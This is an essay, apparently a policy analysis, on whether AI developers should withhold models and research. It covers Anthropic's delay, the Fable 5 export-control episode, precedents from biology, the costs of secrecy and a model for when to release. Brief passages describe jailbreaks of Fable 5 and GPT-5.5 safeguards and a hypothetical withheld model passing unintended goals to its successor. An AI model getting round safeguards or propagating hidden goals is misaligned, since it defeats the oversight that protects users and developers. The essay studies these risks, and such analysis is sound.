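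### Where the people and computing power went

Anthropic wants to use the six weeks mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

A company could announce such a delay and then use it to make its models more capable. The best evidence that Anthropic is not doing this is that it has moved staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders.

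If 100 people work on safety for six weeks, they do about eleven and a half person-years of work. That is a substantial addition, though people new to a subject are slow at first. Its significance would be easier to judge alongside the number of people who stayed on capability research. Some of those who moved may also have had less to do, because the training run they would have worked on was no longer starting in November. It matters a good deal whether they return to their previous work in January. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

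Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones. It is replacing outside software with its own, improving its training data and the tasks its models practise on, and assessing important new algorithms for safety before using them. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That work can be divided among many people, so moving staff to it should help quickly, but repairs that Anthropic would have made anyway don't count as benefits of the delay.

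The evidence on computing power is much weaker. The restricted clusters change where Anthropic trains its models but don't determine how much computing power goes to safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the notes to Amodei's essay, smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Anthropic therefore loses less than six weeks of progress, and it is still using some of its computers to develop the next generation of models.

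A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the essay raised the further doubt that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining several models, in which case it would have spent the next weeks on their later training regardless of what it announced. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Both comments are guesses, and figures for the share of computing spent on safety before and after November would be far better evidence.

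Even those figures would depend on what counts as safety work. Cleaner training data, for example, can make a model both better behaved and more capable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield discussed this problem on the Redwood Research blog in November, because limiting the computing for capability work requires defining capability work.

Outside evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and promised them access similar to that of employees. Thezvi thinks Anthropic has not fully kept this promise, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice and stop if it could no longer build AI safely. The decision in January also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether its progress is satisfactory. An evaluator could hold the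 company to a more specific condition, such as a set of attacks that the new clusters must withstand before pretraining begins.

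## Using the time for law and policy

Governments and scientific bodies can use a delay to write rules for a technology before it spreads. Premise 3 is hard to satisfy here, because officials have to learn of the danger, agree on a response, write it down and bring it into force before rivals catch up. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up on hacking. Two episodes in biology suggest what rule-makers can finish in that time.

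### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In September 1973 Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, writing in *Science* on behalf of the members of a conference, asked the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the subject. Paul Berg of Stanford chaired it, and in July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

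Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. The full pause lasted only the first seven of those months, and scientists worked under the Asilomar precautions for the remaining 16.

The pause helped to produce the rules, because scientists who wanted to get back to work had a strong reason to settle the conditions quickly. But Singer and Söll had asked for a committee ten months before the pause, so the NIH might have written similar guidelines without it, with the experiments already under way. The scientists paused research but did not withhold any publications, because the basic technique had been in print since 1973. The guidelines bound only people with NIH funding, and Congress considered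 bills to cover everyone else but passed none.

### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2013

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each engineered a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. On 20 December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. A month later 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year.

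On 29 March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents, including H5N1. The next day the board changed its mind about the papers, having seen revised versions. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

The withholding preceded the March policy but probably did not cause it. The same board had proposed an oversight system in 2007, and the government had left it unused for almost five years. Officials had already had plenty of time, and the new factor was alarm over the experiments.

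The researchers' pause more plausibly led to a rule. When they ended it in January 2013, work conducted or funded by the United States was still to wait until the American government had set its conditions, which the health department published in February. The Dutch government had used an existing law to make Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April 2012.

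### From ChatGPT to SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 34 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* cites those 34 months to criticize Amodei, who expected very powerful AI within one or two years and still wanted to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules later. It argues that if a fairly mild law took almost three years, nobody should expect a stricter one in less than a year.

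A legislature needs less than the 34 months once it has started. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it became law less than nine months later, though he and his colleagues had learned a good deal from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Even nine months is longer than the four to seven that open-weight developers have recently needed. Congress has been slower. A federal framework for AI was still a discussion draft in June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

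A law can still be useful if it comes too late for the model that prompted it. SB 53 came far too late for ChatGPT but applies to every large model released since it took effect. Withholding one model for six months is a poor way to get a law that covers that model, but it may still help if legislators use the time to finish a bill that covers later ones.

### The weeks after Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair, warned the heads of some of the largest American banks about the model, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). It helped that the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, a White House adviser explains in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs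 About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120. A legal commentary on Mondaq dates the block to 30 April. Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion on 2 June, so the government's caution may have delayed some defenders' access by a month.

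An executive order took longer. President Trump was due to sign one on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would become licensing. The draft would have let officials examine a model for up to 90 days before its release. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days.

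*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether its model is capable enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the order to concern about Mythos but finds that this concern barely changed the administration's approach. Most of the major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

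On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory restriction. It used export controls to forbid any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. In the jailbreak, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said GPT-5.5 and other public models could also do.

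Anthropic had a reason to play the problem down, but thezvi's *AI #173* makes a similar case from outside the company. An attacker can use a repair to locate the original flaw, so a developer could block this route only by making the model worse at ordinary programming.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The models came back on much the same terms as before. As at Asilomar, people who wanted to resume had a reason to agree on conditions. The 18 days put pressure on Anthropic, but there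 is little sign that anyone needed them for technical work.

The voluntary vetting process was ready by the start of August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define which are advanced enough to count. The White House showed companies the final document but did not let them photograph it, and Axios later learned that it includes no process for publicly reporting incidents before a model's release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the public had still not seen the document. That month, Google voluntarily gave the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

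### Which measures fit within a lead

The table counts from the event that raised the alarm in each case.

| Measure | Counted from | Time taken | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the banks | Mythos Preview announcement | Same day | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos Preview announcement | 8 weeks | Federal agencies |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview announcement | 9 weeks | Anthropic |
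| Federal vetting process | Mythos Preview announcement | 17 weeks | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| US policy on dangerous biology | Advice to withhold the H5N1 details | 14 weeks | Federal agencies |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Berg's letter | 23 months | Scientists with NIH money |
| SB 53 | ChatGPT's release | 34 months | Large AI developers |

Everything that took less than five months came from the executive branch, and was mostly advice, instructions to its own agencies or an invitation to companies. The exception was the export controls, which could take effect within hours because Congress had passed the underlying law years earlier. A government that wants to use a short lead therefore depends heavily on powers it already has. International rules take even longer. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now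 alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

Legislatures can also hurry after a disaster. The USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Frazier and Rozenshtein want a proper vetting process now because they expect the alternative to be "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. They published that warning 17 days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. By the time of the letter, Trump had signed the order, but the process it called for did not yet exist, so Anthropic and the government argued about the jailbreak by telephone.

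### Announcement or delay

All of this followed Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, but the announcement may have prompted more of it than the delay did. Bessent and Powell met the bankers on the first day, before the delay could have made any difference. The H5N1 policy likewise followed alarm, after years in which time alone had achieved nothing.

A company that seems to have a danger under control may reduce the pressure on a government to act. While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, eight weeks of argument produced a voluntary scheme. Within days of a public release, the government imposed a binding order. The comparison is imperfect because the order also depended on the report of a jailbreak and on two months of earlier discussion. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on the day it was announced, officials would still have called the banks,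 and might well have gone further.

A delay can give the government time to make a rule before harm occurs. If Anthropic had released the model immediately, anyone could have used it during the eight weeks before the executive order. But other companies' releases limit how long this advantage lasts, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after only 16 days. The government had more time before open-weight models caught up, about five months by Lambert's estimate. It finished the vetting process in four months but excluded open-weight models from it.

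Officials can't use a lead they don't know about, even if secrecy makes it longer. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos without saying so, they would have had no reason to act. Amodei says the company had already been withholding the model since February, and the public could make no use of those first two months.

A developer can also warn the government privately. Szilard did so in 1939, while he was pressing physicists to keep fission results secret. He helped draft a letter about the danger, which Albert Einstein signed, and President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days of receiving it that October. Private warnings suit measures that the executive branch can take alone, but they do little to help pass statutes, because legislators debate in public. They also let the developer choose what officials hear.

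### The case for ordinary policy

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that episodes like Mythos do not justify extraordinary state powers. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal government process. The June 2026 suspension came after their essay but closely fits this description. The government acted on a fear of misuse, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and officials gave the company no detailed written reasons.

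They object less to voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders time if officials do it well. They worry that a government trying to keep capabilities from spreading for longer than a few months would have to restrict open-weight models, then license releases, and tighten both as training got cheaper. They recall that the American government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

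Political abuse is another danger. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns that officials who help choose a model's first users could use that power against companies they are in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

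Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products, and better screening of DNA orders. These defences work no matter who builds the dangerous model, so they still work when another laboratory publishes. Toner's adaptation buffer requires much the same work, and she sees delay as a way to get more of it done.

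Their proposal also has trouble with premise 3, as they largely admit. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the federal government is not known for competence at such tasks. If ordinary policy takes years, a delay of a few months hardly helps unless the alarm gets that policy started. The alarm over Mythos did start some of it. Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences, a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and help for rural hospitals and local utilities. Agencies had 30 days to issue the instructions and form the clearinghouse. The order set no deadline for making hospitals' computers safe, and any spending under it depended on money that Congress had yet to provide or that agencies could find in existing budgets.

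## What withholding costs

Lost sales are the easiest cost of withholding to count, and they fall mainly on the developer that withholds. Most of the other losses fall on people who had no part in the decision. Premise 4 requires the gain from the delay to exceed all these losses combined.

| Cost | Who bears it | How it grows | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed uses | Customers and the people they serve | Every month, faster once use has spread | Use of earlier models after release |
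| Lost revenue | The developer and its investors | Every month | Sales of comparable models |
| Defenders without access | Organisations outside the chosen group | Sharply once attackers catch up | Flaws that newly admitted organisations find |
| Slower repairs | Users of the flawed product | For as long as nobody sets a deadline | Patching times with and without disclosure |
| Lost scrutiny | The public, governments and other researchers | With the gap between internal and public models | Size of that gap, and claims that later prove wrong |
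| A rival setting the terms | Anyone the capability affects | All at once | Chance of a rival's release, times the harm from its terms |

### Uses and revenue that have to wait

A two-month delay can cost users more than they would have gained in the first two months, because people take time to learn what a new model is good for. Suppose a model would save its users $1 million in the first month, $2 million in the second and so on up to $10 million in the tenth, after which a better model replaces it. It would save them $55 million in all. If the developer releases it two months late and the replacement still arrives on time, users have it for only eight months and save $36 million. The delay costs them $19 million, so an estimate based on the $3 million they would have saved in the first two months would be far too low.

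Adding the developer's lost revenue to this figure would count some money twice, since users pay the developer out of what they save.

A developer can reduce the loss by using the withheld model internally and publishing the results. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Other mathematicians can check and use a published proof without access to the model. But they can't give the model their own problems, so the company chooses what the model works on.

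ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that holding back releases might not give China the lead, although many people fear it would. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely, for instance by training on the answers of American models. If American companies all held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from in that time, and the gap might hardly change. The American companies would lose revenue, though it would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. The argument depends on the American companies all waiting, because Chinese developers could learn from any that did not.

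### Defenders outside the circle

A week after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to offer it to the highest tiers of a programme with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to an AFP report in The Standard, OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred more automated checks on who users are and what they want to do.

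A small group with access to the model can still protect many people, because many people run the same software. When Mozilla fixes the flaws the model found in Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer without needing access to the model. This is the best reply to OpenAI, but it applies only to shared software. A hospital may also depend on a booking system that one contractor wrote for it years ago, and nobody at Apple or Mozilla has any reason to look for flaws in that system.

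The hospital loses little by not having access to the withheld tools while attackers also lack the capability. Once attackers have it, the hospital must defend itself without tools that better-connected organisations have been using for months. A long delay therefore hurts outsiders much more than a short one if attackers catch up before it ends.

One could measure the harm from withholding by looking at the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic admitted in June. Most of the serious flaws they found in their own systems in the first few weeks had probably been there in April, so they could have fixed them two months earlier if they had been admitted then.

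Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that government officials would approve access one customer at a time, and that he hoped for a general release only a couple of weeks later. This approval process was even more centralised than the arrangement OpenAI had objected to in April.

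### Why secrecy can slow a repair

When a developer keeps a danger secret, fewer people can look for a defence. If one group would take twelve months on average to find one, the first of four such groups working independently would take three, by the same arithmetic as for four rivals. Extra groups help much less when the slow step is testing or installing the defence.

Secrecy also lets people put off the work. If few others know about a flaw in its software, a company can leave the repair for next year, and its customers won't complain because they don't know about the flaw.

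*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether disclosing a flaw makes software makers patch it faster. It combined records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to software makers, with records from SecurityFocus, a website about computer security. It estimated that, at any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. If the chance of a patch stayed constant from day to day, a flaw that would take 50 days to patch in secret would take about 20 days once it was public. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

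Software makers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled. According to the earlier version, this may be because CERT had closer contact with them and analyzed the flaws. If so, a good intermediary can speed up repairs without telling the public anything.

The team's original study is better evidence than a later analysis of its data, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). The post first plots flaws from 2001 to 2003 and finds that makers took longer to patch the public ones, possibly because people reported the worst flaws privately and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model. But the output printed for the first model seems to show the opposite. Private reporting has a positive effect on average,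 and in this type of model a positive coefficient means a faster patch. Either the post labelled the variable the wrong way round, or its first model found that makers patched private flaws faster. The model also fits the data poorly.

Faster patching may not reduce harm. In the example with constant rates, publication replaces 50 days in which few people know about the flaw with 20 days in which every attacker can read about it, so users are better off only if enough attackers already knew.

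A deadline can provide some of the pressure without immediate publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models an authority that gives a software maker a protected period to release a patch. The length of that period affects how quickly the maker works and how good the patch is. A developer that withholds an AI model could likewise give software makers a release date.

But a deadline helps only if people have been putting the work off. The volunteers who asked Anthropic in May to send its reports more slowly were short of time, and a deadline would not have given them more.

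### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders learn a lot about a model by using it. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. On that evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because by May it had its own test results for Claude Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 to itself, the lack of public reports would not have been evidence about what the model could do.

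From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interview about 15 staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own published figure was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, adds that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

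METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so it was withholding facts about its research in addition to withholding models. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

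In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Brinton used a chart in METR's report to calculate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. By this calculation, the internal models led by an average of about five points on Anthropic's own capability index between late February and late September, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. METR did not publish this as a finding.

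Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the index rose by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards. The five-point gap is therefore about two months of progress at the newer rate, or four at the older one. Withholding did not cause all of that gap, since a company needs some time to test and prepare any model for release.

Outsiders can't easily check the index itself. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's public index. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index put it on the existing trend. The lack of data also hinders people who think AI companies exaggerate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI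 and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real work than forecasts suggest, but makes little use of Anthropic's figures because the company has not released enough detail.

A gap between internal and public models may also be dangerous. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company should not delay a public release unless it also slows development and internal use. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to build its successor. If the unreleased model has goals that its developers did not intend, it could pass them on. Delaying the public release would not prevent this, and would give outsiders less chance to notice or study the problem. The post is tentative. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release lets rivals use the model in their own research.

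METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that a thief could steal a model's weights even if the company only stores them. A withheld model may also have fewer safeguards than a public one. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

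Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. That would remove much of the gap but also give companies a strong reason to release dangerous models early.

### Telling caution from competition

Companies also withhold research to stay ahead of competitors. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes an Ars Technica article based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini model look worse than others. A current researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the 2017 paper on the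 transformer, the design behind today's large language models, if it were written now.

Much of the harm from withholding AI papers falls on universities. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how companies attracted academics by promising they could keep publishing, then asked employees to keep their work secret after ChatGPT intensified competition. Academics who can't afford to train large models have few ways besides these papers to learn how the best ones work.

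Withholding research can delay criminals and help sales, whether the company's motive is safety or profit. The motive still matters because it affects what the company will withhold next and when it will stop. Companies often have both motives. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

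The research a company withholds and its conditions for release are some evidence of its motive. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a competitor's model usually wouldn't help a criminal, so fear of misuse can't explain withholding it. A company worried about misuse should be willing to publish once a defence works, whereas a company protecting its lead would wait until competitors had caught up. A blanket six-month embargo on strategic papers isn't tied to any particular defence. If a company states its condition for release in advance, outsiders can later check whether it kept to it.

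Whether a company shares its work with competitors is a less useful sign of whether it withholds for safety or profit. A company that only wants to keep a hacking method from criminals could safely show it to another laboratory's security team. But if competitors would speed up, as McCandlish worries, both safety and profit are reasons to keep the work from them. An independent evaluator or a government could still examine it in confidence. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

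People also tend to believe a company that gives up money, although outsiders can't easily tell how much it has given up. On the day Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, its shares rose by 15.9%, according to WPXI. Share prices rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not punish the company that day. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere. He also sees a commercial interest in them, because cheaper open-weight models threaten the leading companies.

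### Costs that arrive all at once

The losses from missed revenue and postponed uses grow each month, so a developer can stop withholding when they become too large, but a rival's release can change the situation in a day.

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. It had roughly similar hacking ability and came with safeguards to block dangerous requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI therefore set the terms on which the public first got this level of ability, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had no effect on them. Anthropic's customers still had to wait for Mythos, but the wait now gave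 the public less protection.

The Brown students had done much the same to OpenAI in 2019 by posting their replica while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a rival carelessly releases the same capability, and that this would do as much harm as ten months of ordinary harm from withholding. Over six months, withholding does six months of ordinary harm, and the risk of a careless release adds the expected equivalent of another 4.7 months. The actual outcome will differ from this average, because there is a 53% chance that no careless release happens and a 47% chance that one does its full harm.

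Only part of that harm results from withholding, because the rival might have released its model on the same terms anyway. OpenAI was probably going to release GPT-5.5 whatever Anthropic did. By releasing first, Anthropic might have persuaded customers and officials to expect stricter safeguards, or it might only have given attackers an extra two weeks.

Theft can be worse than a rival's release, because a criminal group that steals a withheld model and keeps it to itself has a model that most defenders don't.

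Ending a delay can also cause a sudden change. If a company trains three successive models and releases only the third, the public has to adjust to three steps of progress at once. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that people would be less prepared for such a jump than for a series of smaller ones. A company can give some warning by publishing test results while it withholds the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

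## Estimating the value of a delay and when to end it

A developer deciding how long to withhold a result has to weigh the harm a delay prevents against the harm it causes. A simple model for this uses five numbers: how much harm a rival would do each month with the result, when the rival would get it if the developer publishes, when the rival would get it otherwise, how long defenders need to prepare, and how much harm each month of withholding causes. In practice most of these numbers are guesses, but the developer can use the model to find which ones most affect the estimate.

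### Harm and coverage

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous result at month 0 and defenders start work immediately. Their coverage, the share of potential victims who are protected, grows steadily from zero to 100% at month *D*. A rival gets the result at month *T* and would do harm at a rate of *h* a month if nobody were protected. Because the rival can harm only unprotected people, the rate of harm at month *t*, between *T* and *D*, is *h*(1 − *t*/*D*).

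On a graph, the harm is a triangle. It starts at month *T* with a height of *h*(1 − *T*/*D*) and slopes down to zero at month *D*. Its area is half the base times the height:

total harm = ½ × (*D* − *T*) × *h*(1 − *T*/*D*) = *h*(*D* − *T*)²/(2*D*)

The harm is proportional to the square of the time between the rival's arrival and full coverage, so halving that time cuts the harm to a quarter. Delaying the rival by one more month prevents about *h*(1 − *T*/*D*) of harm, which is the harm rate multiplied by the share of people still unprotected when the rival arrives. That share shrinks as the delay grows, so each month of delay prevents less harm than the month before.

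### A worked example

Let *h* be 10, in the same unit as the costs, such as millions of dollars. Defences take nine months, and withholding costs 2 a month. A rival can apply published work in one month and would rediscover the result independently at month 5.

| Months withheld | Rival arrives at month | Total harm | Harm saved by the last month | Net gain over publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
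| 0 | 1 | 35.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 27.2 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 20.0 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 0 | 16.7 |

Withholding for four months prevents 26.7 units of harm and causes a loss of 8, for a net gain of 18.7. A fifth month prevents no further harm, because the rival arrives at month 5 anyway, and it causes a further loss of 2.

The developer doesn't need an exact figure for *h*. Withholding for four months prevents more loss than it causes whenever *h* is above 3, so a developer who thinks the true figure is between 5 and 50 can withhold. The time defenders need, *D*, requires more care because withholding can change it. If secrecy keeps useful people from helping and stretches *D* from 9 months to 14, the harm after a four-month delay is 28.9. The delay then prevents only 6.6 of harm but still causes a loss of 8, for a net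 loss of 1.4 compared with immediate publication. The delay's benefits and losses are equal when secrecy adds about 4.7 months to the defenders' work.

If defenders can't start until the developer publishes, withholding delays the whole triangle without shrinking it. The harm is still 35.6, and the developer has given up 8 to postpone it.

Rivals also obtain the result at different times. Suppose a state causes 4 of the 10 units of monthly harm and would have the result at month 1 whatever the developer does. Criminals cause the other 6 and would get the result when it is published or when they rediscover it themselves at month 5. Withholding for four months then prevents 16 units of harm instead of 26.7, and the net gain falls to 8. A developer that assumed every rival would need until month 5 would overestimate the gain by more than half.

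The crudest assumption is that coverage rises in a straight line. Organisations usually install a patch quickly or very slowly, so real coverage tends to rise fast and then level off. The early months of a delay then save less than they do in the model, because more people are already protected when the rival arrives. However, some stragglers may stay exposed long after month *D*.

### The stopping rule

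A developer should release the research when the monthly saving from withholding it has fallen to the monthly cost, or when withholding no longer delays anything, whichever comes first. Money already spent on withholding shouldn't affect the decision, since releasing won't bring it back.

The monthly saving equals a monthly cost of *c* when *h*(1 − *T*/*D*) = *c*, which gives *T* = *D*(1 − *c*/*h*). In the example, this break-even point corresponds to the rival arriving at month 7.2. The rival needs a month to apply what it reads, so the matching release date is month 6.2. Rediscovery comes before then, so the developer should release at month 4. If withholding cost 6 a month instead of 2, the break-even point would come before rediscovery, and the developer should release after 2.6 months.

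The break-even condition can also be written without dates. With *h* at 10 and *c* at 2, the developer should release once 80% of potential victims will be protected by the time a rival could use the result. Someone tracking patch installations can check this directly, even if nobody knew in advance how long installation would take.

Rediscovery is harder to observe. Withholding for another month helps only if no rival has made the same discovery, so the developer should multiply the monthly benefit by the probability that none has. In the example, with one rival that has the same chance of succeeding each month and takes 12 months on average, the best time to release is after about five months. With four such rivals, it is after about two and a half months if the first to succeed does all the harm.

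Those figures assume that the developer can't tell whether a rival has succeeded. If it could tell, it would release as soon as a rival succeeded, and otherwise keep withholding for up to about six months with one rival or five and a half months with four. Watching for signs that a rival has caught up, such as new open-weight models or attacks that use the withheld method, can therefore make a much longer delay reasonable.

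### Why a disclosure deadline should be neither zero nor infinite

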